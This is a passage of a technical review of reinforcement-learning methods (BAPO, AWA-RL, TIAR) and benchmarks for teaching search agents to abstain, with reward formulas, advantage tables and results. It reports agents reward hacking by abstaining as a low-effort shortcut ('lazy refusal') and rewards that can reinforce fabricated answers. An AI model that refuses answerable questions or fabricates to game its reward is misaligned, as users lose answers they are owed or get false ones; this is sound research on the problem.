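The other approach is to write questions that no search could answer. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 889 of these to test agents in *HopRefusalBench*. They started from existing questions that had a false premise, lacked necessary context or asked for something nobody knows. They then followed links between Wikipedia pages to add one to four ordinary steps before the flawed step, after it or both. A language model merged each chain into one question. An invented example is "What did the composer of *The Magic Flute* dream about on the night before he died?", where a search can identify Mozart but not the dream. In a manual check, 80 of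 89 sampled questions passed, so perhaps one in ten has some defect.

The best of ten large models, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, declined for the right reason on 55% of questions where the flaw came last, but on only about 30% where it came first or in the middle. All ten did best on false premises, which a retrieved page can contradict, and worst on missing context. Nine of the ten models correctly refused less often when they had access to search. Some of them answered anyway, while others used all eight searches without giving a final response, as Qwen3.6-27B did on 55% of questions.

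### Does the habit carry over to failed searches?

An agent trained on unanswerable questions is useful mainly if it also abstains when its search misses an answer that exists. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on this because they tested only answerable questions. In agents trained from scratch, abstention carried over to these questions and was most common on the hardest set. With 30% unanswerable questions in training, the agent abstained on 75% of MuSiQue questions and 37% of HotpotQA questions. But its accuracy on MuSiQue fell from 27.4% to 9.4%, a loss of about two thirds of its correct answers. Zhang and colleagues don't separate rollouts that found the evidence from those that didn't, so it is unclear how many abstentions followed a failed search.

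Abstention learned from questions with a built-in flaw seems less likely to carry over to failed searches on sound questions. Xie and colleagues count a refusal as correct only if it identifies the flaw, so an unexplained "I couldn't find it" doesn't qualify. They took their three causes of unanswerability from *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), which similarly defines an appropriate abstention as one that stops searching and states that the question is fundamentally unanswerable. That statement would be false after a failed search on a sound question. An agent trained to these standards could become good at spotting false premises and still guess Ralph Pappier's birthplace when no page connects him to the film.

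Deleting passages is closer to the situation developers care about, because the agent faces an ordinary question and a search that fails. Chandradevan and colleagues used this method only to test existing agents, though they cite other work as showing that training on irrelevant, missing or misleading evidence can teach a model to abstain. A direct test would be to train an agent on each question both with and without its evidence, then measure how often it abstains on questions whose evidence was left in place, separately for searches that found the answer and searches that missed it.

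Such training would do more harm to models that remember many facts, such as Claude Opus 5.5, because a reward that accepted only "not found" when the evidence was missing would train them to withhold answers they know.

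## Credit for abstaining only when every attempt fails: BAPO

A developer who adds unanswerable questions to the training data has to decide in advance which questions an agent should abstain on. Liu and colleagues propose Boundary-Aware Policy Optimization (BAPO), which bases that decision on the agent's own attempts. GRPO already samples a group of rollouts for each question. If none of them is correct, BAPO treats the question as beyond the agent's ability and gives every abstention in the group a credit of 0.5. If even one is correct, abstentions get no credit.

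Groups without a correct rollout usually provide no signal under an outcome-only reward, so other teams try to avoid them. For example, Zhang and colleagues attempted each candidate question several times before training and dropped those on which every attempt failed. BAPO instead uses these groups to teach the agent to abstain.

### The reward in two groups

BAPO's correctness reward is the F1 score of the answer, or −1 for a malformed response. The credit comes on top:

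$$R_i = R_i^{\text{correct}} + \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if rollout } i \text{ abstains and } R_j^{\text{correct}} \le 0 \text{ for every } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The table applies this to two groups of eight. Both contain two abstentions, and all wrong answers score 0.

| | 1 correct, 2 abstentions, 5 wrong | 2 abstentions, 6 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for abstaining | 0 | 0.5 |
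| Advantage of the correct answer | +2.65 | none in the group |
| Advantage of an abstention | −0.38 | +1.73 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer | −0.38 | −0.58 |

In the group with a correct answer, BAPO works the same as an outcome-only reward, so it discourages abstentions as much as wrong answers. An unconditional credit of 0.5 would have given those abstentions an advantage of +0.71. BAPO reinforces the abstentions in the group without a correct answer.

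The condition also lowers the break-even confidence from the 50% of an unconditional credit. Under BAPO, an abstaining rollout collects the credit only if the other seven fail. If those seven all answer, each with probability $p$ of being right, the expected credit is $0.5\,(1-p)^7$, which equals $p$ when $p$ is about 15%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation raises the threshold to about 22%. (These figures follow from the formulas and assume that rollouts succeed or fail independently.)

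Two-option questions fall outside the scheme almost entirely, because seven coin tosses nearly always include a lucky hit.

### What counts as a failed group

The paper describes a failed group as one without a correct answer, but its formula requires every correctness reward to be 0 or less. These conditions differ because F1 can be positive for a wrong answer. The difference is much larger if F1 compares characters, as the paper says it does. If the reference is "McComb, Mississippi", the answer "Houston" scores about 0.17 because it shares an *o* and an *s*. Even "I don't know" shares two letters and scores about 0.15. Taken literally, the formula would give credit for abstaining only when no response in the group shared a letter with the reference.

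The training program can't have worked that way. In the 14-billion-parameter run, the average credit rose to between 0.25 and 0.3, so the program must have found many failed groups. It may compare words instead of characters, or require a minimum score to count an answer as correct. The paper doesn't specify the method, and only the training code can confirm it.

If the program compares words and counts any overlap as success, the partial score of "Jackson, Mississippi" cancels the credit for every abstention in its group. Like plain F1, BAPO would then reward near misses more than abstentions on some questions that no rollout answered correctly.

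### Why the condition alone was not enough

Liu and colleagues first tried the conditional credit by itself on a 3-billion-parameter agent. The agent increasingly abstained on difficult questions, and its accuracy improved less than with ordinary correctness training. They describe this as reward hacking, in which the agent used abstention as a low-effort shortcut. This raises the question of how the agent could exploit credit that was available only after every attempt had failed.

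Part of the answer is that an untrained agent fails for lack of skill. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model answered about 25% of the test questions correctly under a prompt that allowed abstention, and the training questions came from a set built to be hard both with and without tools. Suppose an agent could answer a question half the time after training but only 10% of the time before it. Seven attempts by the untrained agent would all fail 48% of the time, so an abstention would earn the credit in nearly half of such groups, and the agent would learn to give up on a question that it could have learned to answer.

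The condition also weakens as more rollouts abstain, because those rollouts can't produce the correct answer that would cancel the credit. Suppose the agent gets a question right 30% of the time. If the other seven rollouts all answer, they all fail only 8% of the time, so abstaining earns about 0.04 on average, far less than the 0.30 from answering. If six of the seven abstain, the one remaining attempt fails 70% of the time, so abstaining earns 0.35 on average, more than answering. This mechanism is inferred from the reward and the paper doesn't test it, but it fits the behaviour that Liu and colleagues observed.

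### Delaying the credit

BAPO's main control is to withhold credit for abstaining until the agent has learned to search. During this exploration stage, the credit is available only while abstentions are below 5% of responses. The stage ends when the validation score has not improved for five consecutive steps. After that, the credit is available for the rest of training, subject to a check on each question.

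The 5% floor keeps the agent abstaining often enough for the credit to reinforce abstention later. At that rate, about a third of groups of eight contain at least one abstention. When Liu and colleagues removed the floor, their agent stopped abstaining and never resumed.

In the 14-billion-parameter run, the exploration stage lasted about 60 steps. The whole run would have had about 156 steps, based on two passes through 5,000 questions at 64 per step, so the credit for abstaining began before the agent had seen every training question once. The abstention rate then rose from 5% to above 25%, while the correctness reward kept rising, but more slowly.

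The timing of the switch depends on a validation set of only 80 questions. Each question is worth 1.25 percentage points, and the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 5.6 points, so five steps without improvement could easily be chance. The 80 questions also come from the test sets of the four benchmarks used for the final results. They affect only when the switch happens, but a separate validation set would have been better.

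### Withholding the credit when answers vary

After the switch, BAPO counts the different answers in each group. If a group of eight has four or more, BAPO turns off the credit for abstaining on that question. Liu and colleagues reason that varied answers mean the agent is still exploring, and that rewarding abstention would end that exploration too soon.

In the example group with two abstentions and six wrong answers, the abstentions presumably count as one answer. They then earn credit only if there are at most two different wrong answers, such as four attempts that say "Shanghai" and two that say "Buenos Aires". With three or more different wrong answers, every reward is 0, so the model learns nothing from the group.

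It is odd to withhold the credit here, because an agent that names five different birthplaces in eight attempts is almost certainly guessing. Kalai and colleagues cut wrong answers sharply by having models abstain when just two answers disagreed. BAPO instead concentrates its credit on questions where the agent repeats the same wrong answer or has already begun to abstain. Withholding credit when answers vary is defensible as a temporary measure, since they may converge on the right one with more training. But if they never converge, the agent finishes training without having learned to abstain on the questions where it is most obviously guessing.

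The control also weakens when abstention becomes common. If six attempts in a group abstain, only two can give other answers, so the group can never reach four and the credit always applies.

### Resampling failed groups

Some groups contain neither a correct answer nor an abstention, so BAPO has nothing to reward. After the exploration stage, the program resamples these questions up to twice, stopping once the agent answers correctly or abstains. This allows up to 24 attempts per question.

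Liu and colleagues present resampling as a way to estimate more accurately whether a question is beyond the agent. But the program doesn't take the extra samples when the first eight rollouts already include an abstention, which is when it is about to give the credit. Resampling may do more to find abstentions than to check them. If the agent abstains on a question 5% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one abstention rises from 34% in eight rollouts to 71% in 24.

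Resampling had a small effect. Two extra rounds raised the 3-billion-parameter agent's accuracy from 43.4% to 44.8% and its precision from 50.9% to 52.8%. A third round changed almost nothing.

### Results on four question sets

Liu and colleagues trained the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct from scratch on 5,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The agents could search a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia at most three times per rollout, and each query returned five passages. Liu and colleagues compared these agents with GRPO agents that they trained for correctness alone.

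The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter agents, with a language model judging the answers. The GRPO agent never abstained, so its accuracy and precision are equal. BAPO's abstention rates can be calculated from its accuracy and precision.

| Test set | GRPO accuracy and precision | BAPO accuracy | BAPO precision | BAPO abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.0% | 58.0% | 66.6% | 13% |
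| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.5% | 57.0% | 64.1% | 11% |
| MuSiQue | 29.5% | 29.5% | 38.8% | 24% |
| Bamboogle | 57.6% | 57.6% | 61.5% | 6% |

On the 725 test questions, the GRPO agent gave 370 correct answers and 355 wrong ones. The BAPO agent gave 361 correct answers and about 260 wrong ones, and abstained about 104 times. That is roughly 95 fewer wrong answers and 9 fewer correct ones. MuSiQue had no questions in the training data and was the hardest set for both agents. The BAPO agent abstained most often on that set and lost no accuracy there.

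The other sizes followed the same pattern. The 3-billion-parameter agent lost almost no accuracy and gained about 8 points of precision. With 14 billion parameters, BAPO averaged 54.0% accuracy and 65.7% precision over the four sets, compared with 56.6% for GRPO on both measures. The paper's summary reports an 11.8% gain in precision and a 2.2% loss in accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter agent, but these are relative changes, equivalent to about 6 and 1 percentage points.

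BAPO seems to preserve the starting model's tendency to abstain more than it adds to it. When prompted to admit ignorance, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model abstained on about 32% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The BAPO agent abstained on about 29% of the questions it missed and gave wrong answers to the rest. Search training raised the number of correct answers from 277 to 361. Ordinary GRPO wiped out abstention during this training, and BAPO prevented that loss.

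A developer could also skip the special reward and filter out doubtful answers afterwards. Liu and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answered about 41% of questions correctly with an ordinary search prompt. When they replaced the fifth of its answers that had the lowest average token probability with abstentions, accuracy fell to 36.7% and precision was 45.8%. When they instead asked the model to look for flaws in its own reasoning, it flagged 69% of its responses and accuracy fell to 17.5%. They argue that an agent's confidence is a poor guide when correctness depends so heavily on what the search returned. But the paper has no results for the same filter applied to the GRPO agent, which would be the natural comparison for BAPO.

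### What the controls contribute

To test how much the controls help, Liu and colleagues removed them from the 3-billion-parameter version. The table gives averages over the four test sets, with wrong answers calculated by subtraction.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness reward only | 45.1% | 54.9% | 0% |
| BAPO | 44.8% | 38.4% | 16.8% |
| BAPO without the check on varied answers | 43.3% | 36.3% | 20.4% |
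| BAPO without either control | 37.8% | 27.0% | 35.2% |

Removing both controls more than doubled abstention and lowered accuracy by 7 points. About 38% of the added abstentions replaced correct answers, whereas the earlier 17-point rise in abstention, from GRPO to full BAPO, replaced almost none. Most of the benefit appears to come from delaying the credit. The check on varied answers accounts for only 1.5 points of accuracy, too little to distinguish from noise with 725 test questions.

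The version without controls still made the fewest errors in the table, 27% compared with 38.4%. The controls protect accuracy and the ability to search, but a developer who considers wrong answers very harmful might prefer the version without them.

The run without the 5% floor suggests how much results vary. With few or no abstentions to reward, it should have been close to ordinary GRPO, but its accuracy was 40.7%, more than 4 points below GRPO's 45.1%. Resampling may explain some of the gap, but if two nearly equivalent runs can differ by 4 points, BAPO's near-equal accuracy at this size is only a rough estimate. The fall from 44.8% to 37.8% is larger and is consistent with the earlier trial of the credit without controls.

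When the floor was raised from 20% to 30%, the agent abstained less, on 25.2% of test questions instead of 30.2%, and its accuracy rose from 39.2% to 41.4%. The 5% floor was the best of the four that Liu and colleagues tried, but they compared the floors on the same benchmarks they used for the main results, which may slightly overstate BAPO's performance.

### Were the abstentions justified?

An agent could reach these precision figures even if some of its abstentions were badly chosen, so Liu and colleagues also checked the questions on which BAPO abstained. They counted an abstention as successful if the GRPO agent of the same size failed the question. To reduce the effect of chance, they judged failure by the best of five attempts, which would normally mean that all five were wrong. On average, 74.7% of abstentions were successful for the 3-billion-parameter agent and 76.7% for each of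 the two larger agents.

If the GRPO agents had abstained at random, about 55%, 48% and 43% of their abstentions would have passed, from the smallest agent to the largest, because those are the shares of all questions they failed in a single attempt. The chance rates would be lower if a question counted as failed only after five wrong answers. So the agents did choose where to abstain, and the largest was the most selective, beating its chance rate by at least 33 points compared with 20 for the smallest. The flat pass rates don't show this because the larger GRPO agents fail less often, as Liu and colleagues note.

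The remaining quarter of the abstentions, about 24 of 104 for the 7-billion-parameter agent, fell on questions that the GRPO agent could answer at least sometimes. Counting all 24 as lost answers would overstate the harm from over-abstention. If an agent solves a question only once in five attempts, a single answer will probably be wrong, and a user may well prefer "I don't know". The net loss of 9 correct answers is a better estimate of the harm.

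The check is weaker evidence of why the agent abstained, because an agent that had learned to recognise hard types of question would also pass, whether or not its own search had failed. Testing whether abstention depends on the search would require comparing abstention on the same questions with and without the evidence available, as Yang and colleagues did for Search-R1.

### Do eight failures mean that a question is out of reach?

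BAPO treats a question as beyond the model's ability when no rollout in the group answers it correctly. The table gives the probability that a group contains no correct answer by chance, assuming every rollout gives an answer and the attempts are independent.

| Chance that one attempt is right | All 8 fail | All 24 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 79% |
| 5% | 66% | 29% |
| 10% | 43% | 8% |
| 20% | 17% | 0.5% |
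| 30% | 6% | 0.02% |

Eight failures are good evidence that the agent succeeds less than about 30% of the time, but they don't show whether its chance of success is 5% or zero. Abstentions reduce the evidence. If six of the eight responses are abstentions, only two are real attempts, and both fail 49% of the time even on a question the agent gets right in 30% of attempts.

Liu and colleagues defend their estimate with a test of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. The share of questions it answered correctly at least once rose with more attempts and levelled off at around 32. They conclude that the remaining failures reflect a real limit and that 24 to 32 attempts are enough to find it. That may be true of 32 attempts, but if the share was still rising after eight, the model could answer some of the questions it fails eight times. The limit is also specific to one model with three searches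 and one copy of Wikipedia. It changes as training improves the agent, and some of the failures counted towards it come from faulty reference answers.

However, a user gets only one answer, so if the agent is right only one time in ten, abstaining is reasonable even though more attempts would eventually succeed. Eight failed attempts work fairly well as a rough test for a low success rate.

A more serious limitation is that the credit depends on the other rollouts. An agent that searches carefully, finds nothing and says so gets a negative advantage if another rollout found the right page or made a lucky guess. And when every rollout in a group fails, an abstention counts as appropriate even after one careless query, as with Reliable RFT. In the paper's example of a good abstention, the 14-billion-parameter BAPO agent is asked about the director of *Winds of the Pampas*. It searches once,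 finds only other films set in the Pampas, and answers "I DON'T KNOW" with two searches unused.

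## Credit set by each question's estimated success rate: AWA-RL

BAPO uses one group of attempts, made during training, to judge whether a question is too hard for the agent. Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning (AWA-RL), published by Zhang and colleagues in July 2026, instead estimates before training how often a model answers each training question correctly. It gives more credit for abstaining on questions the model usually gets wrong. During training, it lowers this credit if the agent abstains more often than expected and raises it if the agent abstains less often.

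A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0. An abstention on question $q_i$ earns

$$r_{\text{ref}}(q_i) = R_{\text{base}}(q_i) - P(E_t)$$

where $R_{\text{base}}$ is a base credit that depends on the question and $P(E_t)$ is a correction that depends on how often the agent is abstaining at training step $t$.

### The base credit and the courage factor

Zhang and colleagues run a model that never abstains on every training question and record its success rate, $p_i$. They raise any rate below 0.05 to 0.05, which limits the credit on the hardest questions. The base credit is then

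$$R_{\text{base}}(q_i) = 1 - p_i^*, \qquad p_i^* = \max(p_i,\, 0.05)^{\gamma}$$

Zhang and colleagues added the exponent $\gamma$, which they call the "courage" factor, to counter the drift towards "lazy refusal". The exponent lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 1$ the credit is the share of attempts that failed. A smaller exponent moves $p_i^*$ closer to 1 and so shrinks the credit.

If the model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and $\gamma$ is 0.2, then $p^* = 0.1^{0.2} \approx 0.63$ and the base credit is about 0.37. For a question it answers correctly 90% of the time, the base credit is about 0.02.

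### The correction for the batch's abstention rate

Each training step uses a batch of questions. AWA-RL treats $1 - p_i^*$ as the rate at which the agent should abstain on question $i$, so the expected abstention rate for a batch of $B$ questions is

$$\mu = \max\left(1 - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i^*,\; 0.05\right)$$

The program compares this with the observed rate, $\hat{\mu}$:

$$E_t = \frac{\hat{\mu} - \mu}{\mu}, \qquad E_{\max} = \frac{1-\mu}{\mu}$$

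$E_t$ is 0 when the two rates agree, −1 when no rollout abstains and $E_{\max}$ when all of them do. The correction is

$$P(E_t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{E_t}{E_{\max}}\,\bigl(R_{\text{base}}(q_i) + 1\bigr) & \text{if } E_t \ge 0 \\[2ex] E_t\,\bigl(1 - R_{\text{base}}(q_i)\bigr) & \text{if } E_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

The credit falls linearly from its base value to −1 as abstention rises above the expected rate, and rises to 1, as much as a correct answer earns, as abstention drops below that rate.

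Suppose the expected rate is 30% and the observed rate is 60%. Then $E_t = 1$ and $E_{\max} \approx 2.33$. For the question with a base credit of 0.37, the correction is $1.37 / 2.33 \approx 0.59$, which lowers the credit to about −0.22. A wrong answer still earns 0, so an honest abstention now earns less than a fabricated answer. This holds for every question in the batch, including one at the 5% floor, whose credit falls from 0.45 to −0.17. If the observed rate had been 15%, the credit on the first question would have risen to 0.68.

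To stop the credit from jumping with every batch, Zhang and colleagues replace $E_t$ with a running average that gives equal weight to the new value and the previous average, and round the result to the nearest 0.1. If abstention jumped from its expected rate to 60%, the credit would fall only to about 0.08 at that step. It would approach −0.22 over the next few steps if the excess continued.

### Where answering and abstaining break even

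Zhang and colleagues say the base credit creates an equilibrium. On questions the model usually gets right, they write, the expected reward for answering, $p^*$, exceeds the reward for abstaining, $1 - p^*$. With $\gamma = 0.2$, $p^*$ exceeds $1 - p^*$ at any success rate above about 3%.

But the expected reward for answering is $p$, not $p^*$, because the reward function gives 1 for a correct answer whatever the value of $\gamma$. On the question with a 10% success rate, the paper's comparison is 0.63 for answering against 0.37 for abstaining. The actual comparison is 0.10 against 0.37. Before the batch correction, the break-even point is the solution of

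$$p = 1 - p^{\gamma}$$

which is about 0.245 for $\gamma = 0.2$. The base reward therefore favours abstaining on many more questions than the paper's comparison implies.

| $\gamma$ | Base credit at $p = 0.1$ | Base credit at $p = 0.5$ | Break-even success rate | Break-even implied by the paper's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 38% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 28% | 6% |
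| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 24.5% | 3% |
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 19% | 0.4% |

These thresholds apply to an agent that knows only how hard a question usually is. An agent that can also judge how its search went should compare its current confidence with the credit for abstaining on that question. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and $p = 0.5$, it should abstain after a failed search if a guess has less than a 13% chance of being right. At $p = 0.9$, even a guess with a 3% chance is worth making. AWA-RL therefore gives almost no credit for admitting a failed search on a question that the agent can usually answer.

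The batch correction then works against the base credit. Suppose half the questions in a batch have a success rate of 90% and half have 10%, with $\gamma = 0.2$. An agent responding only to the base credit would abstain on all the hard questions, or 50% of the batch. But the expected abstention rate is about 19%, so the correction would cut the credit on the hard questions to −0.15, making guessing better than abstaining again. Abstaining and guessing on a hard question both earn 0.10 when the agent abstains on about 35% of the batch, or 71% of the hard half. This calculation assumes that the agent abstains only on the hard questions and maximises its expected reward. The break-even point in practice therefore depends on what else is in the batch.

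### What normalisation does to the credit

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes much of the information about the question's difficulty. The table shows two groups of 16 rollouts on a question with a base credit of 0.37. It shows each group with no credit, with the base credit, and with the corrected credit of −0.22, and omits the separate citation scores.

| Group | Response | No credit | Credit 0.37 | Credit −0.22 |
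|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 4 abstentions, 10 wrong | Correct | +2.65 | +2.34 | +2.56 |
| | Abstention | −0.38 | +0.45 | −0.79 |
| | Wrong | −0.38 | −0.65 | −0.19 |
| 4 abstentions, 12 wrong | Abstention | no signal | +1.73 | −1.73 |
| | Wrong | no signal | −0.58 | +0.58 |

In a group with no correct answer, the size of the credit cancels out, as it does with a fixed credit. The estimated success rate affects such groups only by helping to determine the credit's sign.

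Yang and colleagues prove that the same cancellation occurs with penalties on wrong answers, and they tested its effect. With a penalty of 0.1, which should make an agent abstain only when its confidence is below about 9%, ordinary GRPO raised the abstention rate on answerable questions to 61–79% within 50 steps. When they subtracted the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, abstention varied with the size of the penalty as intended. These results support the earlier explanation of why a fixed credit of just 0.05 made Zhang and colleagues' agent abstain almost every time.

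AWA-RL avoided that collapse even though it keeps the division and its base credits are often much larger than 0.05. The batch correction is probably why. A fixed credit is always positive, so every group without a correct answer reinforces abstaining. Under AWA-RL, the credit turns negative once abstention becomes too common, and those same groups then discourage abstaining.

The drawback of that protection is that while the credit is negative, training on a group in which every answer is wrong reinforces those answers. The model would learn nothing from such a group under an outcome-only reward, so while the excess lasts, AWA-RL encourages fabrication on those questions more strongly than the reward it replaces.

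Zhang and colleagues didn't train an agent with the base credit alone, or with a fixed credit and the batch correction. If a fixed credit with the correction worked equally well, developers wouldn't need to estimate each question's success rate.

### The training set-up and the citation reward

Zhang and colleagues used the same setup as their fixed-credit runs, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 5,000 training questions and three test sets. The training questions came from MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, so the agent saw no HotpotQA questions during reinforcement learning. Each search returned five passages, and each training step used a batch of 256 questions.

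They replaced the penalty for drifting from the starting model with a control that prevents the model's choices from becoming too predictable, so that the model keeps trying different responses.

AWA-RL filters out questions that the model always got wrong or always got right. The agent therefore has to learn to abstain using only questions it sometimes answers correctly.

The agent must also cite the documents behind its answer, and a larger language model scores the citations in two ways. Coverage, $R_{\text{cov}}$, measures how much of a prepared list of necessary facts the cited documents contain, from 0 to 1. Redundancy, $R_{\text{red}}$, penalises irrelevant or repeated citations and takes the value 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Without it, an agent could get full coverage by citing everything it had retrieved. The program normalises each score within the group, written $\mathrm{Wh}$, before adding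 them:

$$A_i = 2\,\mathrm{Wh}(r_i) + 3\,\mathrm{Wh}(R_{\text{cov}}) - \mathrm{Wh}(R_{\text{red}})$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for the answer or abstention.

Coverage has the largest weight, so citations can easily outweigh the credit for abstaining. Suppose half of a group cites all the necessary facts and the other half cites none. The coverage term then adds 3 to the advantage of the successful searches and subtracts 3 from the others. An abstention after a failed search will usually end up with a negative advantage, but so will a guess after the same search. If both cite the same documents, their citation terms are equal, and only the answer reward determines which gets the higher advantage. An agent that abstains can still earn coverage by citing the facts it found.

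One of the paper's examples does this. The question asks how many miles of highways there are in the city where the Yongle emperor greeted the person to whom an edict was addressed. The agent inferred that the city was probably Nanjing and found a passage about its highways, but the text was missing the number and reads "there are of highways". After six searches and rejecting its own estimate, the agent answered "not enough information" and cited the passages that identified the city and described its roads. The reference answer is 140 miles. The passage also gave the density of highways, so the agent could have estimated the total by looking up Nanjing's area, but its reply was accurate about what it had found.

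### Results by courage factor

The table gives averages over the three test sets, with wrong answers calculated by subtraction. The rows for $\gamma = 0$ match the results of ordinary training with no credit for abstaining.

| Starting point | $\gamma$ | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Cold start | 0.125 | 54.5% | 33.0% | 12.5% | 62.8% |
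| Cold start | 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| Cold start | 0.25 | 50.9% | 26.6% | 22.5% | 66.4% |
| Cold start | 0.5 | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% | 69.9% |
| Cold start | 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 73.8% |
| From scratch | 0 | 49.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| From scratch | 0.125 | 48.7% | 40.9% | 10.4% | 53.7% |
| From scratch | 0.2 | 45.9% | 29.5% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| From scratch | 0.25 | 44.1% | 29.0% | 26.9% | 58.1% |
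| From scratch | 0.5 | 38.1% | 22.4% | 39.5% | 60.5% |
| From scratch | 1 | 32.2% | 31.8% | 36.0% | 47.5% |

Zhang and colleagues recommend $\gamma = 0.2$. After a cold start, this setting raised precision from 0.559 to 0.662 and lowered accuracy from 0.552 to 0.529, with an abstention rate of 19.2%. Per 1,000 questions, the agent gave about 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer correct ones. A fixed credit of 0.2 had left about as many wrong answers but 4 points fewer correct ones, so AWA-RL did choose better where to abstain. (The published precision is the average over the three sets. Pooling all 3,000 questions gives about 65.5%.)

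The trade-off was best at the lowest setting, $\gamma = 0.125$, where wrong answers fell by more than 10 points and correct answers fell by 0.7. Between $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 1$, more than a third of the added abstentions replaced correct answers.

Training from scratch also worked, although it produced a weaker agent. At $\gamma = 0.2$, wrong answers fell by about 20 points and correct answers by 3.4. At $\gamma = 1$, the agent gave fewer correct answers, gave more wrong ones, and abstained slightly less often than at $\gamma = 0.5$. Generous credit early in training may have removed much of the reason to learn to search. The courage factor controls the abstention rate predictably after a cold start, but in training from scratch it does so only up to about 0.5.

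Zhang and colleagues chose 0.2 using the same test questions on which they report results, which may make that setting look slightly better than it is. They also seem to have trained each setting only once. Their two supposedly equivalent sets of runs without credit for abstaining differed in accuracy by 0.8 points after a cold start and 2.1 points from scratch. The 2.3-point accuracy loss after a cold start could therefore be partly noise, but the 10-point gain in precision is much too large to be explained by noise.

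The averages hide large differences between the test sets. The next table compares ordinary training with $\gamma = 0.2$, both after a cold start.

| Test set | Accuracy, no credit | Accuracy, AWA-RL | Precision, no credit | Precision, AWA-RL | Abstained, AWA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 39.2% | 39.5% | 39.3% | 45.8% | 13.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.1% | 50.8% | 60.9% | 77.1% | 34.1% |
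| HotpotQA | 67.4% | 68.4% | 67.6% | 75.7% | 9.7% |

All of the accuracy loss came from 2WikiMultiHopQA. On the other two datasets, the agent abstained more and still answered slightly more questions correctly. The gain on HotpotQA suggests that what it learned about abstaining carried over to a dataset it hadn't trained on.

The cold-started AWA-RL agent abstained two and a half times as often on 2WikiMultiHopQA as on MuSiQue, although it was much less accurate on MuSiQue. A credit based on difficulty should have produced the opposite pattern. The team's other cold-started agents also abstained most on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so the cause probably lies in the cold start or the questions, and AWA-RL didn't override its effect. When Zhang and colleagues trained an agent from scratch at $\gamma = 0.2$, it abstained most on MuSiQue, at 38.7%, compared with 18.7% on HotpotQA and 16.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

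### The released agent in another team's tests

Yang and colleagues also gave their questions with hidden evidence to the released AWA-RL agent, which abstained on 0.0% of them. On seven ordinary question sets, its precision and its composite score of accuracy and precision were both 35.9%. The two can be equal only if the test recorded no abstentions there either.

These figures are hard to reconcile with an abstention rate of 19.2% in Zhang and colleagues' own tests. Yang and colleagues used each agent's own prompt, and AWA-RL's prompt permits abstention. They returned three passages per query instead of five and allowed four searches instead of up to 20 turns, but less evidence should lead to more abstention. Perhaps the released agent does not abstain outside its training conditions. A scoring program that failed to recognise "not enough information" as an abstention would also produce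 this pattern, by counting every abstention as a wrong answer. Reading a sample of the agent's responses would show which explanation is right.

The released agent's model card, Hugging Face's *AWA-RL*, warns that reliability depends on retrieval quality, prompting, decoding settings and the type of question. It doesn't give the courage factor used in training, and a value close to 0 would make a very low abstention rate unsurprising.

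### Estimating the success rate

AWA-RL needs an extra round of attempts on every training question before training begins. Zhang and colleagues accept this extra computation to get a faithful estimate of each question's success rate, and name substitutes that need less computation as a goal for future work. They don't report how many attempts they used. With 16 attempts on each of the 5,000 questions, the estimate would take 80,000 rollouts, compared with 400,000 in the five passes of training. Their filter for very easy and very hard questions already requires several attempts per question, so a developer could use the same attempts for both.

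Even 16 attempts give only a rough estimate of a question's success rate. A question with a true rate of 12.5% might easily produce one success or four. With $\gamma = 0.2$, its base credit would be 0.43 after one success and 0.24 after four.

The estimate also goes out of date, because AWA-RL fixes it before training while the agent keeps improving. If the agent answers a question correctly 10% of the time at first and 60% later, the base credit is still 0.37. With $\gamma = 1$ the credit stays at 0.90, so abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering, even though the agent has largely learned to answer the question.

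In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems by estimating the success rate during training as $\hat{p}$, the share of correct answers among the rollouts in the current group that gave an answer. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1, and they derive a credit of $1 - 2\hat{p}$ for abstaining. Adding 1 to these rewards and halving the results gives 1, 0 and $1 - \hat{p}$, which is AWA-RL's base credit with $\gamma = 1$.

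Pan and colleagues found that changing the credit changes the advantages of all the other responses in the group, because it changes the group's mean and standard deviation. This drawback also applies to AWA-RL. In the earlier group of 16 with two correct answers, for example, a credit of 0.37 lowered the advantage of a correct answer from +2.65 to +2.34. This weakens the learning signal from correct answers on hard questions, where they are rare. When Pan and colleagues put their credit directly into the reward, average accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with a fixed reward of 0 for abstaining.

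AWA-RL calculates the advantages with the fixed reward and then adds $1 - 2\hat{p}$ to the advantage of each abstention. In a group with two correct answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers, $\hat{p}$ is one third, so each abstention's advantage rises from +0.30 to +0.63 while the other advantages stay the same.

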